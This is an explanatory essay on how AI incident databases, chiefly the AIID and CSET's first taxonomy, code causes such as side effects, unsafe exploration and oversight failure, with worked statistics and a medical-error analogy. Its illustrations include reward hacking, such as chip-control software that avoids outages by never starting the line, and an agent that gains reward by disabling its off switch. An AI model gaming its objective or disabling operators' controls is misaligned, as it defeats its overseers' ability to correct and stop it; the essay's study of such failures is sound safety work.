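# How AI incident code sets decide which safety problems can be recorded

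## Incident records, codes and the three safety problems

An AI incident database is an archive of events in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. One example is the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors gather news articles, legal allegations and other public disclosures, sort them by event, and publish the result for anyone to search or download. The AIID aims to make similar incidents less likely. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of an incident database to computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each reported software flaw one agreed identifier. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 incidents added to the AIID between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618.

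Suppose a reader wants to know how often AI systems cause side effects, meaning damage to things that have no part in the system's task. She searches an AI incident database for "side effects" and finds nothing. AI systems may seldom cause such damage. They may cause it often, but the people who described the incidents may have filed it under a broader term. Or those people may never have had a term for it, in which case the search would find nothing however common the damage was. To tell these explanations apart, she has to know who assigns the search terms to incidents and what list they choose from.

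### From report to record

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how a record is currently made. Someone submits a source, such as a newspaper article, with its address, title, author, date and full text. In the database, this submission is called a report. An editor then checks whether the event already has an entry. If it does, the editor adds the report to that entry, since a second newspaper's account or a later lawsuit is not a new event. If it does not, and the event meets the database's admission rule, the editor opens a new entry with its own number, the incident ID. By 2024, the database held more than 3,000 reports on some 750 incidents, or about four per incident, according to Paeth and colleagues.

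The editor writes the incident entry from scratch instead of copying it from the press. The entry has a title, a date, a neutral paragraph of about 500 characters, the alleged developer and deployer of the system, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. It has no field for the cause. The paragraph should mention how AI was implicated, but editors describe this in their own words, so the wording varies between entries.

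The editors also decide where one incident ends and another begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID records the scandal as a single incident, though Paeth and colleagues point out that the harm to each family could count as a separate incident. The number of incidents therefore doesn't show how many victims there were or how many times a system went wrong.

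The AI Incident Database (AIID) records an incident's causes in a later step, if at all. It lets research groups annotate incidents using what it calls taxonomies. A taxonomy consists of fields, each of which is a question about the incident, such as how autonomous the system was. A code is one permitted answer, such as "High". A taxonomy's fields and codes together make up its code set. The AIID's *List of taxonomies* includes CSETv1, a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which covers technical causes; and the MIT AI Risk Repository.

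Annotation is slow and lags behind the archive, so filtering by a code finds only the incidents that someone has already coded. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the archive held more than 750 incidents. The CSET harm taxonomy covered 214 of them (at most 29%), and GMF covered 188 (at most 25%).

### Closed lists, open tags, residual codes and free text

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, which documents an early CSET taxonomy, has examples of every kind of field. The "Level of autonomy" field has a closed list of values. "High" means that no human helps execute the action, "Medium" that the system generates a decision and a human oversees what follows, and "Low" that the system supports a decision that a human makes and carries out. Because annotators have to pick from the list, a search for "High" finds all 31 incidents they labeled that way, without anyone having to guess at synonyms.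 But annotators cannot record a distinction that the list's designers did not foresee.

The field for AI tools and techniques uses open tags instead, which annotators can create as they work. These tags include both a family of methods, "machine learning", and a task that a system does, "environmental sensing". An open list lets annotators record a new problem as soon as it appears, but it can also split one problem across several names. In the field for functions and applications, "Facial recognition" and "image recognition" have eight incidents each, and the counts don't show whether the annotators meant two things or one.

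Most closed lists also have a residual code for whatever fits no other code. There are two kinds, which are easily confused. One is for cases where the annotator can't determine the answer. In the field for intent, for example, "Unclear" applies when the evidence is contradictory or too thin to decide. The other is for answers the list lacks. In the field for physical hardware, one annotator chose "Other" and added "Medical system". If a closed list has "Unclear" but no "Other", an annotator who knows what went wrong but finds no code for it must choose the nearest code or leave the field blank.

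The remaining option is free text. CSETv0 has fields for a one-sentence description of each incident, a longer description of up to a paragraph, and a description of the AI system. An annotator can describe a side effect in these fields, but a reader can find it only by guessing which words the annotator used, and free text provides no count of such incidents.

Fields also differ in how many codes they allow per incident. For intent, annotators marked 72 incidents "Accident", 24 "Unclear" and 4 "Deliberate or expected". These add up to 100, as do the counts for deaths and for public-sector use, so each incident evidently got one code in each of these fields. In the field for the system's functions, "Cognition", "Perception", "Action" and "Unclear" add up to 210, an average of about two codes per incident. A one-code limit matters a good deal for causes, because an annotator who records one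 cause has to leave out the others.

Designers have good reason to keep lists short, because each extra code gives annotators another boundary to disagree about. Under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should have enough categories to be useful but not so many as to be unwieldy, and its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes between annotators. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement among CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it. A missing code may therefore not be an oversight.

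### Three problems from a research agenda

The names of the three safety problems come from machine learning research, not incident reporting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It lists five research problems and illustrates each with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Two of the five, reward hacking (the robot games its own measure of success) and distributional shift (conditions differ from those in training), matter here only because they are related to the other three.

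A side effect is damage that a system does, while pursuing its objective, to things the objective does not mention. For example, a cleaning robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the robot's learning. Its objective rewards a clean office and gives no weight to the vase, so the robot will break the vase for even a tiny gain in speed. The designer wanted the office cleaned within the limits of common sense, though she specified only the cleaning. She can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the office also has walls and electrical sockets, and she cannot list everything the robot might damage.

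Unsafe exploration arises because a system that learns by trial must sometimes take actions that do not look best on present knowledge, to find out what they do. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Some common learning methods pick actions at random or rate untried actions optimistically, without trying to avoid dangerous ones. At worst this loses points in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. Engineers often write rules by hand to prevent such harm, such as one that makes the helicopter climb whenever it is too low, and this works as long as they can foresee what might go wrong. Amodei and colleagues named the research goal safe exploration. The corresponding event is harm done by an action that a learning system tries in order to learn from it. This excludes harm done by a robot that has finished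 learning, even if it also puts its mop in the outlet.

The third relevant problem, scalable oversight, arises when thorough evaluation takes too long to do often. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone. People could help check this by saying whether they have lost anything, but the robot can ask them only occasionally and otherwise has to do the right thing with limited information.

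Supervision can also fail after training is over, and for reasons other than cost. Suppose a caretaker watching the robot on a camera sees it head for the socket with a wet mop, and presses a stop button that does not work. Neither missing information nor the cost of her judgement caused this failure. *Oversight failure* is the wider term for both this case and those where supervision costs too much: the people or tools meant to supervise a system fail to notice, judge or stop what it does. Current guidance gives a good deal of space to systems in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a principle of interruptibility: the people running an AI agent must be able to halt it, change its course or undo what it did whenever they choose, and the agent must have no way to disable the controls they use. By that standard, a working stop button is not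 enough if nobody can undo what the agent has already done.

The problems overlap. Amodei and colleagues observe that training signals based on quick checks make side effects worse, because a thorough inspection would lead to a penalty for the broken vase, while a glance at the floor would not. They also consider having a human approve risky exploratory actions, but note that an agent may take too many, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge. One accident can therefore involve two or all three of the problems, but a field that takes only one code cannot record this.

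### Specification, robustness and assurance

Five problems are a fairly long list for an annotator, and researchers soon grouped them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) did so with a formal criterion. Each of its small grid games has a reward *R* that the agent receives and a hidden performance function *R\** that captures what the designers want. The problem is one of robustness if *R* and *R\** are identical, and one of specification if they differ.

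In the side-effects game, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one at every step. The short route pushes a box into a position from which the agent can never move it back. The hidden score deducts 5 or 10 points for this, depending on the position, but the visible reward does not, so the game falls under specification. In the exploration game, a robot must cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. Here the two scores agree, but the robot must avoid the water while it is still learning, so the game falls under robustness. By the same criterion, the off switch falls under specification, because an agent can raise its visible reward by disabling the switch. Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight because it was hard to build as a grid game.

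In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and other researchers at DeepMind added a third category, assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, the programme of a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, follows their division. It describes specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its operation. CSET groups safety problems under the same three headings.

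| Problem | Amodei and colleagues | Leike and colleagues | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Wrong objective | Specification | Specification |
| Safe exploration | Right objective, poor learning | Robustness | Robustness |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too costly to evaluate often | Left out | Not listed |
| Interruptibility | Not among the five | Specification | Assurance |

Side effects and exploration stay in the same categories. Interruptibility moves from specification to assurance, although the problem has not changed, because the 2017 criterion concerned what the agent is rewarded for and the newer category concerns what its operators can do. The workshop's organisers also listed monitoring under assurance, so the caretaker with the dead button belongs there. Scalable oversight is harder to place, since one could argue for specification because an easily obtained signal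 is a faulty statement of the goal, or for assurance because the problem lies in the checking.

The damage alone also does not show which category a problem belongs to. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because its training included no vases and it has not learned that they are fragile. This is a robustness problem. A robot that breaks a vase to save time has a specification problem, and if somebody tried to stop it and could not, there is also an assurance problem. To choose between these categories, an annotator with a newspaper article about a broken vase needs to know the system's objective, what its training covered and who was supervising it. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that such facts about the inside of a system are often unavailable to anyone who works from public sources.

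### A test for any code set

A code set may give any one of the three problems its own code, defined to cover only that problem. Filtering on that code then returns the events that annotators judged to be instances of the problem, and a low count is at least some evidence that few of the incidents they coded involved it.

The problem may instead be absorbed, meaning that it has no code of its own but fits the definition of a broader one. "Specification" covers side effects, reward hacking and, on the workshop's list, unfairness inherited from historical data. A reader who filters for it gets all of these together and has to open each record to separate them. The count for "Specification" is the maximum number of coded side effects if annotators applied the definition consistently, but the actual number could be as low as zero.

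A code set may also have no code for a safety problem. Harm codes and residual codes do not fill this gap, because neither identifies the cause of an incident. A harm code such as "damage to property" records who or what was hurt but not why, so it would apply equally to the broken vase and to a vase broken by a burglar's drone. An event filed under a residual code such as "Other" is indistinguishable from every other event that fits no specific code, unless the annotator added a note.

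Open tags need a separate rule because annotators can add any code to an open list, but no particular code is certain to be in it. A problem has its own code in such a list only once an annotator creates a tag for it, and only for incidents that annotators code or recode after that.

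## 2021: the first CSET taxonomy and its single field for causes

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor (2021), one of its editors, announced the database's first code set on 8 July 2021 in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*. CSET wrote the taxonomy and applied it to every incident the database then held. McGregor credits a small team that included Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET, and a changing group of Georgetown students who filled in the fields.

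The database now calls this code set CSETv0, because CSET later replaced it with an edition that has no field for causes. CSETv0 no longer appears on the AI Incident Database's list of applied taxonomies, but it still has a page with definitions and counts, and incident pages still show its codes. The introduction to that page is misleading about 2021 because it describes the second edition, in which two annotators classify each incident independently. The same text appears on the page for CSETv1. *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an AI Incident Database essay written when CSETv0 was new, is a better guide to the original method. It mentions several stages of review and audit, meant to keep annotators consistent, but gives no further detail.

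CSETv0 has 28 fields. Most describe the people and places involved (developer, responsible party, sector, location), the harm (type, severity, deaths, financial cost, whether some groups suffered more than others) or the system (its functions, hardware, data and users). Others give dates, relevant laws and free-text descriptions. Only one, "Causative factors within AI system", concerns what went wrong with the system. It appears on incident pages as "Problem Nature".

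This balance suited the taxonomy's purpose, which according to the essay was to inform policy makers of impacts. The essay highlights two sets of figures that can be calculated without the cause field. Physical health and safety accounted for 24 percent of incidents, and of the harms that fell unevenly across the population, 30 percent fell unevenly by race and 19 percent by sex. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) divides taxonomies into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify the harm, and places CSET's work in the second group. CSETv0 mostly belongs in that group too, with the cause field as the exception.

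### Three causes and a residual code

The three causes are specification, robustness and assurance, the categories of DeepMind's 2018 division. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner 2021), a CSET policy brief from the same month as the taxonomy, explains them with invented scenarios. McGregor calls the taxonomy the basis for this brief, and Arnold and Toner worked on both, so the scenarios are good evidence of how they meant the codes to be applied.

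| Code | Definition in CSETv0 | Definition in Arnold and Toner | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or others | The system tries to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended, which leads to unexpected behaviour or side effects | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of features of its environment, changes in it, or the inputs it received | Abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction | 35 |
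| Assurance | Nobody could adequately monitor or control the system during operation | The same | 16 |
| Unknown/unclear | None | None | 22 |

The AI Incident Database's CSETv0 page seems to show at most five values for any field, which cuts some of its lists short. This list has four, so it is probably complete.

The four counts add up to 118, but the one-code fields cover only 100 incidents, so some incidents have more than one cause code. If "Unknown/unclear" always stood alone and annotators gave every incident at least one code, the other 78 incidents share 96 cause codes, and between 9 and 18 of them have two or three. The true number could be higher, because annotators left some fields blank. The counts for level of autonomy and for type of end user each add up to only 91.

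Allowing several causes was a sensible choice. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, faulty wiring gives an airliner's autopilot a false heading, and the autopilot banks hard. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a stabilisation feature dampens sudden movements of the wheel, and the plane crashes into a hotel. An annotator using CSETv0 can record both the false heading, which is a robustness problem, and the pilots' inability to take over, which is an assurance problem.

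### Side effects inside Specification

In CSETv0, side effects fall under "Specification" rather than having their own code. Arnold and Toner name them in their definition of that category. In their clearest example, a power company uses software that decides from minute to minute which plants to run to earn the most money. During a heat wave, the software ramps the turbines up and down rapidly to exploit changes in price. Its algorithm takes no account of wear, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail and bring down the grid. The damage to the turbines is a side effect, like the broken vase in the cleaning robot example.

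In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, navigation apps send drivers down side roads that are empty because the neighbourhood has been evacuated ahead of a wildfire, and the fire traps them. They based it on similar news reports about commuters in California, which the AIID records as Incident 22.

The same code also covers reward hacking. In the brief, a chip manufacturer tells its control software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software overheats the machines that make the chips, so the packaging line has nothing to package, never starts and never has an outage. A reader who filters for "Specification" would get both this failure and the broken turbines, and would have to read the descriptions to tell them apart.

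CSETv0's wording makes the "Specification" code broader still. Arnold and Toner describe a mismatch between what the designer intended and the goal the system pursues, whereas the code's definition compares the designer's intent with how the system behaves. Almost every accident involves behaviour the designer did not intend. For example, the brief describes driverless taxis that brake when they detect a face near the windscreen, and then start braking for a singer's face on bus advertisements. Arnold and Toner treat this as a robustness failure, because the goal of stopping for pedestrians was sound and the advertisements confused the vision system. But nobody intended the taxis to stop for advertisements, so on a literal reading "Specification" applies as well.

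If the students read the definition that way, some of the 45 incidents involved no fault in the objective. This could help explain why "Specification" is the most common code and why some incidents have more than one code, though the totals alone can't confirm it.

The code may also miss some side effects, because its definition depends on somebody's intentions. Suppose a company knows that its delivery robots will tear up the grass beside the pavement and accepts this. The damage is a side effect, because the robots' objective does not include the grass. Yet the robots are behaving as their operator expected, so an annotator could reasonably decide against "Specification". The case would be "Deliberate or expected" in the field for intent. The figure of 45 is therefore a loose upper limit, and only for side effects that the people responsible did not expect.

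### Oversight failure inside Assurance

"Assurance" is a closer match for oversight failure, because its definition is about monitoring and control. How many oversight failures it covers depends on how an annotator reads the words "could not". The pilots in the airliner tried to take control and could not. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, New York hospitals use software to direct emergency calls to hospitals with free beds. On New Year's Day it starts sending calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and patients die in ambulances stuck outside. The dispatchers monitoring the software notice the pattern as it develops but do nothing, because its strange decisions have always turned out well before.

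These dispatchers could apparently have intervened, so an annotator with only the one-sentence definition might conclude that the system was controllable and reject "Assurance". An annotator who had read the brief would apply it, because Arnold and Toner count misplaced trust among the obstacles to assurance, alongside opaque models, poor interfaces and systems that act within microseconds. The count of 16 could therefore leave out cases in which supervisors had working controls and failed to use them.

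The phrase "during operation" also excludes failures of oversight that happen in training. If the office robot throws away somebody's phone because its designers trained it with quick checks, its operators may still have good controls. The natural code is "Specification", since the robot's behaviour does not match what its designers wanted. Most scalable oversight problems therefore fall outside the code that seems made for them.

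### Why exploration fits none of the codes

The chip factory's control software uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. It runs thousands of trials a minute in simulation and sends only the best plan to the real machines, so the meltdown is not a case of unsafe exploration.

Suppose the manufacturer had skipped the simulation. The software's goal is well specified and includes keeping the machines in working order. It sends them an unusual series of commands to test whether this saves energy, and the machines overheat. An annotator who knows all this has to choose a code.

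"Specification" would suggest a fault in the goal, and there was none. Its literal definition applies, but only as it applies to almost any accident. "Robustness" requires the cause to lie in the environment or the inputs. Here the factory was running as usual, the sensors were accurate, and the harm came from an action that the system chose to try. Counting a hidden weakness in the machines as part of the environment would stretch the definition to cover nearly every physical accident, including a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. "Assurance" applies only if supervision also failed. "Unknown/unclear" would be false, because the annotator knows the cause, and the field has no "Other".

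Earlier definitions of robustness could cover exploration. Leike and colleagues placed exploration under robustness, as did the ICLR workshop that adopted the 2018 division. CSET's own introduction to AI safety defines robustness as staying within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. That could include a system that is still learning, since most settings are unfamiliar to it. CSETv0's wording is narrower because it requires the cause to lie in the environment or the inputs. Arnold and Toner discuss side effects and reward hacking but never mention safe exploration.

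Three careful annotators could therefore file the same exploration accident under three different codes, or leave the field blank. A reader looking for side effects at least knows to check "Specification", but CSETv0 has no equivalent code to check for exploration accidents. By the test set out earlier, it has no code for the problem.

The other fields do not help much, because none records whether the system was still learning when the harm occurred. Annotators marked 57 incidents as involving "Action", meaning that the system carried out decisions, and attached the tag "machine learning" to 19. A reader could search for incidents with both labels, but most of the results might involve systems that had finished training long before.

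### Autonomy, near misses and intent

Of the remaining fields, "Level of autonomy" looks most like a record of oversight. Its three levels describe who is meant to decide and who is meant to watch, but not how well anyone did either.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 27* concerns a Soviet warning system that reported five incoming missiles in September 1983. The operator, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a tanker's vision system warns the crew of obstacles, and it works so well that captains on the line have begun to skip the human lookout sometimes. One foggy night it gives no warning, the captain holds his course, and debris tears open the hull. In both cases the system supplied information and a human made the decision, which is how CSETv0 defines "Low" autonomy. Both would therefore get the same code, even though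 human judgement prevented a possible catastrophe in the first case and failed in the second.

"High" autonomy, where no human helps carry out the action, is no better as a sign of failed oversight. Arnold and Toner describe a scenario, modelled partly on the 1983 alarm, in which a missile defence system mistakes a glare on the horizon for a launch and fires interceptors on its own. The military had deliberately removed the human to save seconds. This could be called an oversight failure or a decision to do without oversight, but the code would be "High" either way.

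*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a later scheme for failures of AI agents, requires separate entries for the agent's autonomy and the guardrail outcome, meaning what the safeguard did when it was needed. CSETv0 has an equivalent only for autonomy.

The field for near misses does not fill this gap. Annotators marked 15 incidents "Near miss", 41 "Harm caused" and 44 "Unclear/unknown". A near miss may be due to an alert supervisor or to luck, and no field records what prevented the harm. "Harm caused" likewise covers both incidents where a supervisor failed and incidents that had no supervisor.

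The intent field separates accidents from deliberate or expected outcomes. It defines an accident as harm that arose because the system acted in an unexpected way. A broken turbine, an experiment that melts a machine and an autopilot that overrides its pilots would all normally qualify, so the number of incidents marked "Accident" doesn't show how many were of each kind.

### The case for so coarse a field

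CSET had good reasons to use only three causes. Students did the annotation, they had to cover the whole archive, and they worked from news reports. A journalist may report that a car hit a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking away, but will seldom know what reward the car's software received in training. Pittaras and McGregor note in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders rarely know the exact causes of an incident. In their later work on causes, they used annotators with doctoral-level expertise, who still marked about half of their classifications as only potential. With a longer list in 2021, students would have had to make distinctions that specialists could often only guess at.

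The three codes also matched the decisions that CSET's readers had to make. Arnold and Toner urge the US government to spend more on AI safety research, and they describe that research under the same three headings. If annotators find more specification failures than assurance failures, a legislator has at least a rough argument about where the money should go. A count of exploration accidents would be less useful to her and would mainly interest the engineers who build learning systems.

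Annotators did manage to apply the field. They chose "Unknown/unclear" for the cause of 22 incidents, half as often as they chose it for whether anyone had been harmed. It is odd that they found the cause of an incident easier to establish than its effect. The breadth of "Specification" may partly explain this, because an annotator can apply it knowing only that the system did something its makers did not want.

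The people involved knew the design's limits. The AIID's essay acknowledges that the database still lacked a rigorous technical taxonomy and did not record many technical classifications that could show where future incidents would arise. Pittaras and McGregor similarly regard CSET's short list of causes as suited to broad description.

The lack of detail in news reports does not explain why there was no "Other" code. To use "Other", an annotator needs to know only that the cause is none of the three listed. If annotators could have added a short note to the code, as CSETv0 allowed for hardware, CSET could have learned which causes its list was missing.

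## How a missing code becomes an apparent absence

CSETv0 contains no incidents coded as unsafe exploration, because it has no such code. The count would be zero even if all 100 incidents had been exploration accidents. A chart of the causes shows only those on CSET's list, so a reader may assume that a cause missing from the chart did not occur. Whether a zero or low count is evidence of anything depends on how it was produced.

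### From events to counts

Before an incident can appear under a code, the event has to happen, an editor has to admit it to the database, and an annotator has to work through its record and choose that code. A simple formula combines these steps:

Expected *C*ₖ = Σⱼ (*N*ⱼ × *a*ⱼ × *c* × *M*ⱼₖ)

*C*ₖ is the number of incidents with code *k*. *j* stands for a type of event, such as a side effect, and Σ means adding up the product in brackets for every type. *N*ⱼ is the number of events of type *j* in the world, and *a*ⱼ is the share of them that editors admit. The coverage, *c*, is the share of records that annotators have coded. *M*ⱼₖ is the chance that an annotator gives an event of type *j* the code *k*.

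The values of *M* form a table with a row for each type of event and a column for each code. If a code set has no code for exploration, the table has no column for it, and the count is zero for every value of *N*ⱼ, which is called a structural zero. But exploration accidents still have a row, so annotators have to give them other codes or leave the field blank.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 side effects, 400 exploration accidents and 100 oversight failures occur. Editors admit half of the side effects and four fifths of the oversight failures. Most exploration accidents happen in laboratories where no journalist sees them, so editors admit only a quarter of those. Annotators have coded half of the records, giving each incident one of CSETv0's four cause codes.

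| Type of event (invented figures) | Events | Coded incidents | Specification | Robustness | Assurance | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 200 | 50 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Unsafe exploration | 400 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Oversight failure | 100 | 40 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| Total | 700 | 140 | 63 | 25 | 24 | 28 |

For example, the 20 exploration accidents under "Robustness" come from 400 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4, where 0.4 is the chance that an annotator gives an exploration accident that code.

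Someone who uses the database sees only the totals for the four codes, which don't show that more than half of the events were exploration accidents. The totals are also misleading, since 20 of the 25 incidents coded "Robustness" were exploration accidents. If the number of exploration accidents doubled to 800, the "Robustness" count would rise from 25 to 45, and a reader might conclude that AI systems had become worse at coping with unusual conditions.

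Suppose that CSET adds an exploration code. Annotators give it to 60% of the exploration accidents they code, still file 10% under "Specification" and 10% under "Robustness", and mark the rest "Unknown". The new code's count is 400 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 30. That is far below the true number of accidents, but it rises in proportion to that number, so 800 accidents would give a count of 60. The "Robustness" count drops from 25 to 10, although the accidents themselves have not changed. Unless somebody recodes the old incidents, a reader who compares counts from before and after such a revision will see a false trend.

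A count above zero does not prove that exploration accidents happened either. If annotators wrongly gave the exploration code to one side effect in twenty, the code would have a count of two or three even if there were no exploration accidents. The model also uses the same coverage for all types of event, which would be wrong if annotators started with the most famous incidents.

### Zeros with and without a code

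Suppose a code set does have an exploration code, annotators never miss a case, and none of 100 incidents receives the code. If exploration accidents made up a share *p* of all incidents, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. If the share were 1%, that chance would be 37%, so finding none would not be surprising. At 3%, the chance falls to just under 5%. An analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is no more than about 3%.

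Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of *n* cases has some property, the 95% upper bound on the property's share is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

In practice, annotators miss cases. If they recognise only 30% of exploration accidents, an incident receives the code with probability 0.3 × *p*. The zero count implies that this product is below about 3%, so *p* could be as high as 10%. The 30% is hypothetical, but annotators may well miss many technical causes, since even the AIID's specialists were often unsure of the ones they assigned.

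More generally, the bound is 3/(*n* × *s*), where *s* is the share of cases that annotators catch. With 100 incidents, the bound reaches 100% when *s* falls to 3%, and at or below that share a count of zero rules out nothing. Without a code, *s* is zero and there is no bound, because the count would be zero whatever the value of *p*. A count of zero among 10,000 incidents would lower the bound to 0.03% if annotators had a code and always applied it correctly, but without a code it would be no more informative than a count of zero among 100.

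Both the 3% and the 10% assume a random sample, but a database that depends on news reports is not a random sample of incidents. At best, the bounds apply to the kinds of incident that journalists report. If an exploration accident were a tenth as likely as any other incident to reach the database, a 3% share of the database would correspond to about 24% of all incidents. The rule also assumes that incidents are independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same company. According to the AI Incident Database, Google had developed the system in 18 of the incidents coded under CSETv0. An analyst should therefore treat 3% as the best case.

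### What 45 specification failures could contain

In CSETv0, side effects fall under the code "Specification", along with reward hacking and other problems. In the model, the count of 45 for that code combines several types of event. The database includes only this total, so the number of side effects could be anything from 0 to 45.

This means that anywhere from none to nearly half of 100 coded incidents could be side effects, and annotators may have filed more under other codes.

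Absorption makes trends just as hard to interpret. If annotators code another 100 incidents and find 60 specification failures, the number of side effects may have risen from 0 to 60, or fallen from 45 to 0 while reward hacking became much more common. A funder could not tell from the change in the total whether research on side effects is working.

An absorbing code at least limits how many records someone has to read. To count the side effects, an analyst can start with the 45 records under "Specification". If she read 15 of them chosen at random and found no side effects, she could be 95% confident that the 45 contained no more than 6. To look for exploration accidents, she would have to sample from all 100 records, because no code narrows the search. In both cases, she can identify these problems only if the records describe the system in enough detail.

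### Five explanations for a low count

A code's count might be low or zero because only a small share of the archive has been coded, which a reader can check by comparing the number of coded incidents with the size of the archive. There are five other possible reasons.

| Explanation | In the model | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is rare | *N*ⱼ is small | A count made independently of the database is also low |
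| Editors did not admit the events | *a*ⱼ is small | Known cases have no incident ID |
| Sources do not state the cause | *M*ⱼₖ is small | Known cases have records, but the reports in them leave the cause out |
| The code is missing | There is no column *k* | The reports state the cause, but the code set has no code for it |
| Annotators left the code unused | *M*ⱼₖ is small | The code exists and the reports state the cause, but the annotators chose something else |

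The quickest check is to read the list of codes, which takes a few minutes and shows whether the code is missing. Even if it is, that may not be the main reason for the zero, because several of the explanations can be true at once.

To find out how much each one matters, an analyst needs a list of cases from outside the database. In another invented example, a robotics company gives her a list of 20 exploration accidents. She searches the archive and finds that 12 have no incident ID. Another 5 have records, but the articles report only that a robot "malfunctioned". In the last 3, an article explains that the robot was trying out new movements, and the annotators chose "Robustness" because they had no better code. A new code would have let annotators classify at most 3 of the 20 cases correctly. The designers of a code set could reasonably reply that they should focus on finding better sources.

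An incident can end up under "Unknown/unclear" either because the sources don't give the cause or because the annotator didn't use a code that fit. An analyst has to read the reports to tell which happened. If a second annotator can identify the cause from the same articles, the first one overlooked or rejected the code. If the cause becomes clear only when a court or an investigator publishes new documents, the original sources lacked the necessary information.

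Searching the database cannot establish that a problem is rare. A low count could mean that few cases occurred or that editors or annotators missed most of them. An outside count is necessary, but it also needs checking because whoever made it had to decide which events to include.

### Medical error on death certificates

Independent counts of AI incidents are hard to find, but researchers have tried to check official statistics on causes of death against other evidence. In the United States, doctors, coroners and others fill in death certificates, and each cause of death gets a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the certificates to rank the most common causes each year.

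In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) argued that this ranking leaves out one of the biggest causes. The ICD has no codes for most human and organisational failures, such as poor judgement or a breakdown in communication, so the statistics do not capture them. The paper describes a young woman who went back to hospital after a successful transplant. Doctors gave her several tests, some of them unnecessary. During one, a needle inserted to draw fluid from around her heart grazed her liver and damaged a blood vessel, which later ruptured and killed her. Her death certificate gave the cause as cardiovascular, so her death was counted under a different problem, like the exploration accidents under "Robustness".

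Makary and Daniel acknowledge that a few ICD codes, such as the one for overdoses, allow a reader to infer an error. *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data* examines deaths from adverse events in medical care, but its definition includes unavoidable events. A count of these deaths would therefore include medical errors without distinguishing them, just as "Specification" does with side effects.

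To estimate how many deaths the statistics were missing, Makary and Daniel averaged the rates of fatal, preventable harm from four earlier studies of hospital patients. They multiplied the average, 0.71%, by the 35.4 million hospital admissions of 2013. The result was 251,454 deaths a year, which would make medical error the third most common cause of death in the country.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, thought this very likely to be wrong. They edited a patient safety journal and had no wish to play down medical error, but they objected to almost every step of the calculation. Three of the four studies had each found 14 deaths or fewer. The highest rate came from 9 deaths among 795 patients in three hospitals, and Makary and Daniel extrapolated from these to about 400,000 deaths nationwide. The fourth study, by the company HealthGrades, was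 far larger, but its row in Makary and Daniel's table is inconsistent, giving a rate of 0.71% when 389,576 deaths among 37 million admissions would be 1.05%.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods also pointed out that some of the studies were designed to measure harm and had no method for deciding whether the harm caused a death. Suppose a patient with severe sepsis gets a rash because a doctor prescribed an antibiotic he was known to be allergic to. A week after the doctor changes the drug, the patient dies of organ failure. The error was preventable, but it probably did not kill him. Some of the samples were also unrepresentative. Two of the four studies covered only patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves people over 65, but Makary and Daniel applied those studies' rates to all admissions, including the roughly one in ten that are for childbirth.

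Other researchers have started from deaths and asked doctors to judge whether each could have been prevented. In the largest such study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, reviewers judged 3.6% of deaths at least 50% likely to have been avoidable. Of the roughly 700,000 people who die in US hospitals each year, that would be about 25,000, a tenth of Makary and Daniel's figure. Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, later pooled eight such studies, covering 12,503 deaths. They found that 3.1% were preventable (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 4.1%), which would be about 22,165 deaths a year in the United States.

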